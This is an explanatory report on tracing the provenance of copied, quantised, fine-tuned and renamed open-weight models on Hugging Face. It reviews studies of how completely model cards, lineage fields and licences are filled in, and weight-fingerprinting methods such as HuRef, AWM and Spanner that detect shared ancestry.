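# Provenance and accountability for relabelled and redistributed AI models on public hubs

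## How models are copied, changed and renamed on public hubs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model, change it and publish it again under a new name. Most of this happens on hubs, which are public sites for uploading and downloading models. The company Hugging Face runs the largest one. Each model there has a repository, which is a page and a set of files under an account name and a model name. A model's provenance is the history of its weights, including any earlier models they came from. A repository page may omit or misstate this history, which was the issue in the dispute over a model named Rio 3.5.

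### What a download contains

In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included flint, a text-generation model with 40 billion parameters from an account called RecursiveSI, and, further down, unsloth/flint-GGUF. Unsloth is a redistributor, an account that republishes models it did not train, and GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. RecursiveSI's repository showed about 14,000 downloads and Unsloth's about 178,000, so most people who downloaded flint seem to have taken it from the redistributor.

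Such a user gets a folder of files. In the standard layout that Hugging Face documents for its transformers software library, the weights are in a file called model.safetensors. Large models need several such files, plus an index showing which file holds which layer. The example in the documentation has four weight files totalling 16,060,522,496 bytes, which is about 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. A small text file, config.json, describes the architecture, including the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary, which is the set of units the software splits text into before the model processes it. The uploader describes the model in a file named README.md, called the model card. Much of this is optional, and Hugging Face's *Uploading models* describes a working repository with only two files, the weights and the configuration.

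Uploaders name and describe their own models on Hugging Face. According to the site's guide to sharing models, one command creates a repository under the uploader's account with whatever model name the uploader types. The model card is free text with a block of machine-readable entries at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists entries for the licence, training datasets, test scores and base_model, a lineage field that identifies the parent from which the new model was made. The site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised version or a merge of the parent. The uploader can override that classification, and only the uploader supplies the parent's name. The card itself is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

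Uploaders also make claims about models through repository names. One repository on the October list, with 1.73 million downloads, had a name that began with "Qwen3.8-27B" (a claim about ancestry), included "Uncensored" (behaviour) and ended in "GGUF" (format). All three claims may be true, but the name is not evidence for any of them.

Hugging Face checks uploads for one kind of danger, harmful code. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, a malware scanner checks every file each time the repository changes, and visitors see a warning if it flags one. Another scan covers pickle, an older format for weights that can run code on the user's machine when the file is opened. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that this scan lists the code libraries the file calls and highlights suspicious ones, but that it is not foolproof and safety remains the user's responsibility. The site also shows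 results from JFrog, an outside security firm whose scanner looks for malicious behaviour in model files, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. A repository with harmless files and a false card would pass all of these scans, and the uploader could then make it public by changing a setting.

### Ways of making a derivative

A derivative is a model that someone made from another model's weights. The simplest is an exact copy, made by downloading the files and uploading them unchanged to a new repository. Format conversion stores the same weights in a different file layout so that other software can read them. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. A 40-billion-parameter model takes about 80 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight, more than most personal computers can hold in memory. Quantising it to four bits reduces that to a little over 20 gigabytes but makes the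 model somewhat less accurate. GGUF repositories usually combine conversion with quantisation, which largely explains why they get so many downloads.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and can change any of its weights. An adapter leaves the parent model's weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the correction to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A) is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, under one per cent of the 16.8 million in W. An uploader can publish the adapter alone, which is useless without its parent, or add BA into W and publish what looks like an ordinary full model.

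Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest version is a weighted average, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models of the same shape and α is between 0 and 1. It needs no training data and little computing power. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may have a different shape and need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

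People stack these steps, often across companies. For example, the chip maker NVIDIA publishes a model called AceReason-Nemotron-7B. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's documentation lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as its parent. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made that parent by further training a model from the Qwen family, developed by the Chinese group Alibaba, on text from DeepSeek's own larger model, R1. The final model's page carries NVIDIA's name, but Alibaba and DeepSeek also contributed to the model.

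Most of this is lawful, because developers who release weights usually attach a licence that lets others modify and republish them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that, among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, about 55% of downloads in 2025 went to models with licences for open use and another 10% to models whose licences set an acceptable-use policy. A further 31% went to models with no documented licence, so the evidence supports no stronger claim than "most". Hugging Face encourages the practice, and its *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to offer quantised versions in separate repositories, with the lineage field pointing back to the original.

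Redistributors also make large models fit on small machines and adapt them to particular programs, which the original developers often don't do. Longpre and colleagues compare redistributors to cloud providers in ordinary computing, since they turn a developer's release into something people can run. But redistribution also puts another party between the developer and the user, and that party may have changed the weights.

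### How much of it there is

The best measurements come from the same study, which used Hugging Face's complete weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The records count at most one download per user per model per day, which removes much of the repeat downloading by automated software. Of the 1.88 million models on the hub, the researchers kept the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads. These models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and the analysis covers 2.2 billion downloads.

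Repackaging made up a large share of recent activity. Three groups that mainly convert and quantise other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, counting only models less than a year old. Among the most popular models, quantised ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merges fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Longpre and colleagues stress that downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one person may download a model and never open it, and a company may download it once and serve a million customers. The hub's metadata also often omitted what the popular models were derived from, so the researchers had to hire annotators to record this and other details.

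Downloads are very unevenly spread across models. The study's sample of popular models, which pools the 200 most downloaded of each week, contains 2,875 models and accounts for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report, attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently because it misread how the sample was built. Later, theCUBE Research reported that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with the study. The 851,000 models that had already passed 200 downloads by August 2025 would be 29% of the 2.96 million on the hub a year later, so the newer figure must use a different measure or period.

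The hub has grown quickly. TheCUBE Research puts it at 2.43 million model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, and the hub's own list showed 3,192,960 in late October. Many of the new models are derivatives. A Hugging Face report from the summer, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day through the first seven months of the year. Google's models come next with 82,506 derivatives. Unsloth, a redistributor, is third, ahead of Meta, which develops the widely used Llama models. Many people therefore build on a redistributor's copy, which adds another account to check when tracing their models back.

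The number of models derived from Qwen depends on what counts as derived. In March, Hugging Face reported more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen.

### What counts as provenance

Cisco, the networking and security company, tried to settle the meaning of the term in its Model Provenance Constitution of April 2026. The document accompanies a software tool that compares models' weights, and Cisco's researchers wrote it because two reviewers could look at the same pair of models and disagree, each with defensible reasons, about whether the two were related. Under its definition, two models are related only when the trained weights of one derive from those of the other, or both derive from a common source, through steps that actually took place. Any one of five conditions is enough:

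- direct descent, where training started from another model's trained weights, as in fine-tuning;
- indirect descent, meaning distillation from a teacher;
- mechanical transformation, which covers quantisation, merging, format conversion and pruning (the removal of some weights);
- identity, a byte-for-byte copy;
- transitivity, any chain made up of the other four.

The document also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count. One is independent reproduction. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch, so the two are unrelated. Cisco's tool classified this pair correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). A shared tokenizer is not enough by itself, because a developer can reuse a vocabulary without reusing any weights. The list also includes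 a shared training objective, a shared random seed, a design that two teams reached separately, and dimensions that match by coincidence. Models of different sizes in one family, such as the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, also count as independent, as do T5 and mT5, which Google trained separately despite their similar names.

A narrow definition avoids practical problems. If a similar architecture were enough to establish shared provenance, a licence on one model might apply to every model of that design, and a security alert about one would cause false alarms about the rest. But a narrow definition can also miss shared flaws. The two sizes of Llama 2 came from the same company and were trained on much the same data. A flaw in that data could affect both models, but a search for shared provenance would not connect them.

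Cisco also accepts a link between two models only if it is supported by official documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the files themselves, or a peer-reviewed or widely cited outside analysis. Names and similar architectures are never enough. When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels the pair "independent", on the grounds that a false positive (a finding that two models are related when they were trained independently) can lead to an accusation of breaking a licence. That rule is sensible for an accuser, but a user deciding whether to trust a model should read the label differently, since "independent" may only mean that nobody has shown a connection.

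### The disputed border: training on another model's outputs

The definition's treatment of distillation is its least settled part. Formal distillation creates a provenance link, but training on synthetic data (text generated by another model) does not. Chang and colleagues qualify this rule with the word "currently", which suggests it may change.

Distillation and synthetic-data training are more alike than the rule suggests. Textbook distillation trains the student on the probability p(w) that the teacher gives to every possible next word w, adjusting the student's probabilities q(w) to minimise −Σ p(w) log q(w). Synthetic-data training uses only the word the teacher picked, and reduces −log q(w) for that word. If the teacher picks words according to p, the average of the second quantity equals the first. With enough text, both methods therefore move the student towards the teacher's probabilities,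 though the student learns more from each example in distillation. Neither method copies any weights, so it is a little odd that a definition based on weight derivation includes one and excludes the other.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a borderline case. It descends directly from a Qwen model. Its name also describes it as a distillation of R1, but DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning on text that R1 generated, so Cisco's rule would seem to exclude R1 from its provenance.

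Some evidence suggests that influence of this kind leaves traces. Chang and colleagues studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which start from Qwen weights and some from NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA also documents using Qwen models to generate training data. The researchers counted how many of each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in a large catalogue were Qwen models. For the Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights, Qwen models made up 11.9% of the nearest neighbours when the researchers compared weights, close to Qwen's 12.0% share of the catalogue. When they compared behaviour, using a different catalogue, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the neighbours and 14.9% of the catalogue. Training on Qwen's outputs could explain this gap, though the researchers say they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues and methods, or chance.

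Still, the line has some justification, because generated text is all over the web and a developer may train on another model's outputs without knowing it. A definition that counted every such case would link a great many models, mostly on evidence nobody could check. Cisco lists synthetic data among the open problems and promises to revise the document. For now, a finding of "no shared provenance" under Cisco's definition does not rule out that one model was trained on another's outputs.

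### Five different questions

Provenance is also only part of what a user may want to know. Chang and colleagues separate six kinds of information about a model's supply chain, among them who released it, where its weights came from, what data went into it and who controls it in use. Someone looking at unsloth/flint-GGUF could reasonably ask:

- What are these files? Are they the same bytes that somebody else examined?
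- What do the weights derive from?
- Who published them, and who is behind the account?
- Who stands behind the claims on the card? If RecursiveSI tested its own release, did anyone repeat the tests on the smaller version?
- Who controls the system once it is running: who hosts it, who can update it and who can see what users type?

A model's publisher, the developer of its original weights and its operator can all be different organisations. A hospital that runs an unmodified Qwen model on its own computers is using a model published by a Chinese company, Alibaba, but Alibaba does not necessarily have access to it or any way to change it. If the hospital instead rents one of the Qwen-based Nemotron models from a cloud company, the publisher is American, but the weights still descend from Qwen. The cloud company decides which version runs and may be able to read the prompts.

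## What model cards and lineage fields record

A user who wants to know where a model came from will usually start with its model card, particularly the lineage field, base_model, where the uploader enters the parent's account name and model name. For a quantised copy of flint, for example, the entry should be RecursiveSI/flint. The entry for a merge can list several parents.

### How the hub builds a model tree

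Hugging Face uses these entries to build a "model tree", a panel on the repository page that links a model to its declared parent and to any models whose uploaders declared it as the parent. The hub labels each link with a type, which it infers unless the uploader sets one in a second entry, base_model_relation.

Each lineage field records only one step, so tracing a longer history depends on several uploaders. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B can be traced to Qwen only if NVIDIA declares DeepSeek's model as the parent and DeepSeek declares Qwen's. If either company leaves the field empty, the recorded history ends there, and its model is missing from the list of derivatives on the parent's page and from any count based on that list. Such omissions may explain part of the gap between the two figures for Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face gave in March, since the larger one also included models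 that had only a Qwen tag.

A false lineage entry leads anyone tracing a model to the wrong source. Hugging Face's documented upload checks look for harmful code and do not compare a model's weights with those of its declared parent, so a false parent would presumably appear in the model tree just as a true one does.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that the model tree omits models whose uploaders declare a parent but not the type of link. This is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's documentation, according to which the hub infers the type. Either way, users can find the declared parent in the model's README.md.

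### How often uploaders fill in the field

Most repositories have no lineage field. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. Of these, 568,496 (29.6%) had a base_model entry and only 136,890 (7.1%) had an entry for training datasets. They also extracted 12,514 different dataset names from the cards of models with at least one "like" and of those models' ancestors, but could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub.

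The rates seem higher among models that people use. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers only models with more than 100 downloads and reports dataset information for 39.35% of them. The two studies used different tools and dates, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the hub consists of experiments that nobody else has used (only 7.7% of the models in the August 2025 collection had any likes), and their owners had little reason to document them.

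About 1.35 million models had no declared parent, in some cases because the developer trained the model from scratch and had no parent to declare. In the January 2025 snapshot that Ajibode and colleagues used, for instance, 48,168 of the 515,480 models with a task label were for reinforcement learning, where people often train small models from scratch. Other uploaders probably forgot the field or didn't know about it, and a few may have wanted to hide where the weights came from. A blank field doesn't distinguish these cases, and none of the studies estimates how many models belong to each.

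### Licence files and copyright notices

A copyright notice also records origin by naming a rights holder. Common open-source licences require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the notice. If uploaders did so, a renamed copy would still include the original developer's name, whatever the lineage field contained.

Jewitt and colleagues tested how often this happens. They traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and to an application on GitHub that loads the model. They parsed the applications' Python code for commands that load a model, to exclude those that only mention its name. They then took the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application were all labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). A scanning program searched each repository for at least 90% of the licence's text and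 for a copyright statement.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The researchers call this "permissive washing", where a repository has a permissive label but lacks the documents that give the label effect. The two sites probably differ because a separate licence file is a firm convention on GitHub, while on Hugging Face the licence is one more entry in the card. In the wider set of chains, 93.4% of model repositories and 96.5% of dataset repositories had no licence file, compared with 39.8% of applications.

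Well-known organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most followed verified organisations, seven had both the text and a notice. None of Google's 116 had both, and neither did any of the 11 from Unsloth or the 9 from MLX Community. Those two are redistributors, and can hardly pass on a notice that the original developer never wrote.

Developers rarely passed on even complete notices. Jewitt and colleagues found the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 models (27.6%) trained on the few datasets that had both documents. They found the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) from complete models to applications. The first sample is too small to generalise from. Both rates may also be slightly low, because the test looked for an identical string of letters and digits and would miss a credit worded differently.

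The audit did not measure the step from parent to derivative, which matters most for a renamed model. It covered only models whose uploaders, or whose ancestors' uploaders, had declared their training data. The researchers decline to extrapolate their full-chain results to the rest of the hub because they can't tell whether people who disclose their data are also more careful about licences.

### Bills of materials

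An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, data and software that went into a model. The idea comes from ordinary software, where companies use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. With a complete list, users could answer many questions about provenance from a single machine-readable file.

Erfan and colleagues selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face. They ran each through a generator from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The generator reads the repository's card, metadata and configuration, puts the information in a standard format and scores its completeness out of 100. It can only organise what the uploader has already published, unlike tools that record and sign the information during training.

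The average score was 54.31, and every model fell between 46.6 and 68.7. That range is narrow partly because some points are nearly automatic. All 97,940 bills had the required fields, such as a format name and a serial number, which the generator can supply without any help from the uploader. Coverage was much thinner where it depended on the card:

- 73.14% had a licence;
- 16.74% had technical limitations;
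- 13.50% had a link to a research paper;
- 9.76% had an assessment of safety risks.

Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained anything more than placeholder text.

Several other fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every bill. These gaps probably come from the generator more than the uploaders, because intended use is a standard part of a model card and at least a few of the 97,940 cards must cover it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

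A high score means that a repository has many of the expected entries, but the fields in the study's results do not include one for the parent model. A redistributed copy could therefore score well without identifying its source. Redistributed and quantised versions of well-known models were common among the 269 models that reached the top score of 68.7.

### What else in a repository points to the parent

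When the lineage field is empty, the rest of the card may still identify the parent. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) measured how often it does in HuggingBench, a public set of tests that other researchers built from a December 2024 crawl of Hugging Face. In one test, a method must identify the parent of a derived model in each of 2,055 cases, 94% of which are fine-tunes. The published methods use the links between models, datasets and users, but the release also includes the card text, without the machine-readable block at the top.

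Podstawski wrote a simple program that lists model names in the order they appear in a card's text. The right parent was on the list in 54.3% of cases and first in 54.2%, so a card that mentions the parent nearly always mentions it first. The best published method, which doesn't use the card, ranked the right parent first in 44.2% of cases when Podstawski reran it. The two approaches succeed on different models. The published method scored an average of 0.549 and a combination of the two scored 0.831, on a scale that gives 1 point for ranking the parent first, half a point for second, a third for third and so on.

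The test's correct answers came from the hub's own data, so the cases probably include only models whose uploaders had declared a parent. The card's text may well be less helpful for models with an empty lineage field, because someone who leaves the field blank to hide the parent is unlikely to name it elsewhere in the card.

The audit also compared the wording of cards, using a similarity measure on which 0 means no words in common. The typical similarity between a derivative's text and its parent's was between 0.13 and 0.22, depending on the type of derivative. Two models from the same publisher typically scored 0.40, though the text included the publisher's name, which would have raised the score. A derivative's card thus seems to resemble its publisher's other cards more than its parent's. A user who reads only the derivative's card may miss much of what the original developer wrote,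 including any warnings.

The configuration file, config.json, can also contain a clue to a model's origin. Software often saves an entry there called _name_or_path, which records where it loaded the starting model from. In the file for bigjoedata/rockchatbot, for example, the entry is microsoft/DialoGPT-small. Software can write this entry without the uploader's involvement, so it may be present even if the uploader never fills in the lineage field.

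Ajibode and colleagues collected these entries for 317,133 language models, using the lineage field where the configuration had nothing useful. They found a value for 93.46% of the models, but many values were useless to anyone else because they pointed to a folder on the uploader's own computer, such as /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x. Removing those and any parents outside the collection left 150,951 parent-child pairs. A merged model appears in one pair for each of its parents, so fewer than half of the models had a parent that the researchers could identify and study.

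Their collection may be incomplete. It started from a list of 1,048,575 models, which is exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below a header. The crawl for HuggingBench had found 1.2 million models a month earlier, so Excel's row limit may have cut the list short.

### Predicting the missing entries

Ajibode and colleagues also tried to predict missing metadata. Their method, SemFin, uses characteristic differences between a derivative's configuration and its parent's. Derivatives kept 98.2% of their parent's settings on average, but quantised models tend to add a setting for the number of bits, and models fine-tuned to classify text add one for the type of problem.

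SemFin uses the names of the settings in the configuration file, but not their values, along with the tags on the repository page. It discards settings that nearly all models share and any word that would reveal the answer. That leaves 408 possible features, which it weights so that rarer ones count for more. For each kind of entry, a separate classifier made of a few hundred small decision trees predicts the missing value.

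The researchers tested SemFin on 16,579 models whose entries they knew and had kept out of the training data. It correctly identified the model's architecture 97.7% of the time, the software library 94.5%, the task 91.3%, the method of derivation 83.2% and the licence 74.2%. For the method of derivation, the best alternative was a vote among the parent's other derivatives, which gave no answer for about one model in six and was right 68.0% of the time when it did answer.

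These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Uploaders seldom state in a uniform way how they derived a model, so the researchers assigned the "known" methods themselves by searching configuration files, tags and model names for words such as "merged", "lora" or "4bit". The classifier then learned to reproduce those labels from much the same files. Removing the exact words makes this less circular but does not provide an independent check. The test models also had all five entries filled in, and models with missing entries may differ from them.

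SemFin then predicted a method for the 167,089 models without one. This more than quadrupled the number of supply chains with a known method at every step, from 31,795 to 131,788. The 75.9% expansion reported in the paper's summary is the share of the final total that these predictions added. The share of chains made up only of fine-tuning rose from 39.12% to 56.62%, which suggests that uploaders often don't label their fine-tunes.

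SemFin produced the fourfold increase without identifying any new parents. The researchers already had the parents' names from the configuration files and lineage fields, and SemFin predicted only the type of each link. For merges, they kept only the most downloaded parent, so even the completed chains omit some of those models' ancestry. Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. If each prediction is right 83.2% of the time and the errors are independent, two predicted steps in a row are both right only about 69% of the time.

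The researchers also predicted licences for 188,976 models without a known one. They looked for sequences of licences that appear to conflict, such as a parent that forbids commercial use and a derivative whose licence allows it. They found apparent conflicts in 87 of 250 distinct sequences (34.8%) before adding the predictions and in 154 of 419 (36.8%) afterwards. These percentages don't measure the share of models affected, because each sequence counts once however many models follow it. A predicted licence is only a guess about what an uploader would have chosen, and gives nobody permission to use the model.

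The method could be quite useful when a model is uploaded. Ajibode and colleagues propose that a hub could suggest "this looks like a quantised model" and let the uploader confirm or correct it. The method is much less useful to someone investigating a model of unknown origin.

### What producers and consumers report

A survey by some of the same researchers may help explain why so many entries stay empty. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 producers, who had published at least one model on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used such models in applications on GitHub. They sent the invitations between 15 April and 15 May 2026, first to random samples of both groups and then to people who had been active in the past six months.

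Model producers and consumers named similar obstacles to tracing lineage. Information is scattered across several registries, and the models at the start of a chain often lack documentation. Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers traced a model further back than its immediate parent. Producers mainly wanted to establish provenance and reproduce results, while consumers were more concerned with quality and reliability.

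Asked what they look at when choosing a model, 48.8% of the producers who answered rated disclosure of the base model as critical, compared with 25.0% of consumers. Consumers gave more weight to the model's size (40.3%), documentation (37.5%) and licence (34.7%). If most users do not insist on knowing the base model, a redistributor loses little by leaving the lineage field empty.

Producers blamed incomplete documentation on a lack of time and on technical complexity. Producers and consumers also disagreed about where important information belongs, so a producer may record it where consumers don't look. To make up for the gaps, consumers compare several sites, test models themselves and rely on what other users report.

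The survey is small, and its respondents may not be typical. The researchers could contact only people with a public email address, which left 5,981 of 90,351 producers. About 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers they invited replied. People who republish other developers' work under a new name are unlikely to volunteer for a survey about documentation. The answers therefore help explain why people neglect documentation, but they provide little evidence about why some conceal a model's origin.

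### Whether the entries are true

Nearly all of these studies measure only whether an entry exists. A false parent counts as a completed field, so an uploader who copied one model and declared another as its source would slightly raise the 29.6% that Jewitt and colleagues report. Podstawski's test would also count the program's answer as correct if an uploader gave the same false parent in the lineage field and in the text.

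The closest thing to a check on accuracy comes from the work on SemFin, in which Ajibode and colleagues found no contradictions where both the configuration file and the lineage field gave a parent. That is mildly reassuring about honest mistakes, but they do not report how many models they compared, and the two entries may not be independent, since training software can write both. Their argument that developers cannot freely change a configuration file without breaking the model applies to settings such as the number of layers, but not to the entry for the parent. That entry can evidently contain almost anything, as the many references to temporary folders show.

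Accurate entries can also become wrong when someone copies them. HuggingBench came with four collections of background facts about models, and Podstawski found that three of them attached the facts to the wrong items because the files numbered the models differently. In two of the three, no fact was attached to the right model, and the misplaced facts included all the links between parents and derivatives. Each file looked valid by itself, and the error appeared only when Podstawski matched the models by name. Anyone who relies on a third party's map of model ancestry should spot-check it against the hub.

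Hubs could make the lineage field compulsory and accept "none" as an answer, so that developers of original models could state that there is no parent. This would probably prevent many of the omissions caused by neglect. A dishonest uploader could still enter something false, but a false statement is easier to hold against someone than an omission, and easier to test. If an uploader names a parent, anyone with both sets of weights can compare them, whereas with an empty field an investigator has to search through every plausible candidate.

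## Comparing weights

Checking a model's declared parent, or searching for an undeclared one, requires a weight fingerprint. This is a measurement of the weights that stays similar in a model's derivatives and differs in unrelated models.

### Why weights keep a trace of their origin

Developers fill a new model's matrices with random numbers, which training then adjusts in many small steps. A huge number of sets of values would work about equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the random start and the order of the data, so two teams that train the same design on the same text get weights with almost nothing in common, number by number. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and is usually much shorter, so it changes them only a little.

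The usual measure of this is cosine similarity. Write the weights of each model, or of one matrix in each, as a list of d numbers, u and v. Then

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose u and v are independent random lists of d entries, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each product uᵢvᵢ then has mean zero and standard deviation s², so the sum of the d products has standard deviation s²√d. The cosine is this sum divided by a denominator close to s²d, so it is near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a million entries that is 0.001, so a cosine of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations from zero.

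Suppose v is a fine-tuned copy of u, and the change from u to v is r times as long as u and roughly perpendicular to it. The cosine between u and v is then about 1/√(1 + r²). Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, found that r is typically 0.094 between the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and the version fine-tuned for chat, which gives a cosine of about 0.996.

The weights of unrelated models are more alike than independent random numbers would be. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured an average cosine of 0.034 over 588 pairs of unrelated models, which is small but far larger than the 1/√d expected from random numbers for models with billions of weights. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signal between other layers, may explain some of the difference. Their weights are mostly positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models, a problem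 that came up in the dispute over the Korean model Solar. The theory explains why the numbers are far apart, but researchers have to set the threshold by measuring pairs of real models that they know to be unrelated.

A shared random start leaves a much weaker trace than shared training. Ritch compared two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that began with the same weights and used nearly the same text. By the end of training, the distance between them on Ritch's measure was 1.55, compared with a typical 1.568 for unrelated models. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting the random start itself and reports that it works even after prolonged training. Under Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, the two Pythia runs would still count as independent, because they share a random start but no trained weights.

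### Direct comparison and the order of neurons

In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the weights of other models with those of Meta's original LLaMA-7B. Derivatives such as Alpaca and Vicuna had a high cosine similarity to LLaMA, while independently trained models had a similarity close to zero. The team also trained a copy with an extra penalty that pushed its weights away from their original direction, and its performance quickly got worse.

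Direct comparison depends on each weight staying in the same place. In the feed-forward blocks of a language model, one matrix feeds a row of units called neurons and a second matrix combines their outputs. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so swapping two of them in both matrices leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Tang and colleagues reordered all such interchangeable parts of Llama-3.1-8B, and the direct cosine similarity between its weights and the original's fell to 0.043, about the level of an unrelated model.

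HuRef gets round this with products of matrices in which any reordering cancels out. Let X hold the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token (a unit of text) inside the model. Let W_Q and W_K be the two attention matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Reordering the embedding dimensions with a matrix P, and mixing the attention dimensions with an invertible matrix C, changes all three matrices. But the product

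(XP)(PᵀW_Q C)(C⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀXᵀ) = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

stays the same, because PPᵀ and CC⁻¹ are both identity matrices. Two similar products cover the other attention matrices and the feed-forward block. HuRef compares the three products from each model by cosine similarity.

The researchers also turned the products into pictures of dogs so that companies could publish a fingerprint without publishing their weights. Models that share a base get similar dogs. In a test, 72 people judged the pictures correctly 94.74% of the time. Later work mostly uses the products without the pictures.

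In the tests by Tang and colleagues, the products were identical before and after reordering, to four decimal places. They were less stable than the direct cosine under long further training, and more stable under pruning:

| Derivative of Llama-2-7B | Change | Direct cosine | HuRef products |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion more tokens of training | 0.9996 | 0.9993 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 13 billion more | 0.928 | 0.463 |
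| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion more | 0.533 | 0.018 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion more | 0.508 | 0.016 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, before retraining | pruning | 0.030 | 0.572 |

The fall is probably steep because each product multiplies several matrices, so their changes compound. If four matrices each have a cosine of 0.53 with the original, the product's cosine would be roughly 0.53⁴, or 0.08. Most derivatives on a hub get far less training than CodeLlama did. Across seven model families, with a threshold of 0.5, the direct cosine identified 91.7% of related pairs and HuRef's products identified 93.9%. Neither flagged an unrelated pair.

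HuRef's result also depends on which tokens the investigator uses. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, point out that an accuser could pick tokens that make two unrelated models look alike. An accuser who relies on HuRef should therefore choose tokens by a rule that both sides accept beforehand.

### Successors to HuRef

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, takes another approach. Its method matches the dimensions and layers of one model to those of the other before measuring similarity. The researchers tested it on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs included ten for each of six kinds of change: ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, long further training, pruning, conversion of a text model to handle images, and "upcycling", which copies parts of a model to build a larger one. According to *AWM*, the method classified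 all 150 pairs correctly and took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

AWM works only for models that share a tokenizer. Ritch's newer method, Spanner (November 2026), can also compare models with different tokenizers. For every layer, it computes products much like HuRef's and expresses them as relations between the tokens both vocabularies contain. It then treats each model's layers as a set of directions and measures the angle between the two sets. The resulting distance runs from 0 for identical models to π/2 (about 1.571) for models with nothing in common. Reordering or duplicating layers doesn't change the distance.

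Ritch applied common changes to small Qwen and Llama models and measured how far each one moved the weights. Eight-bit quantisation gave a distance of 0.020, four-bit 0.258 and three-bit 0.528. An equal merge of the chat and base versions of Qwen3-1.7B was about 0.145 from each parent. Over 59 fine-tuned models, the median distance from the parent was 0.141. These are the most common kinds of derivative on hubs, and all are far from 1.571, the distance for unrelated models. Models given long further training were much harder to recognise, with a median distance of 1.441, and those that their developers had pruned and then distilled were practically indistinguishable from unrelated models, at 1.565.

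Spanner is also fast and cheap enough for large searches because it makes one compact summary of each model and then compares the summaries. Ritch estimates that comparing every pair among 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters each would take about 17 hours and cost $30 on a rented machine, not counting downloads. The same job would take 86 days and cost about $3,700 with AWM.

### Spectral fingerprints

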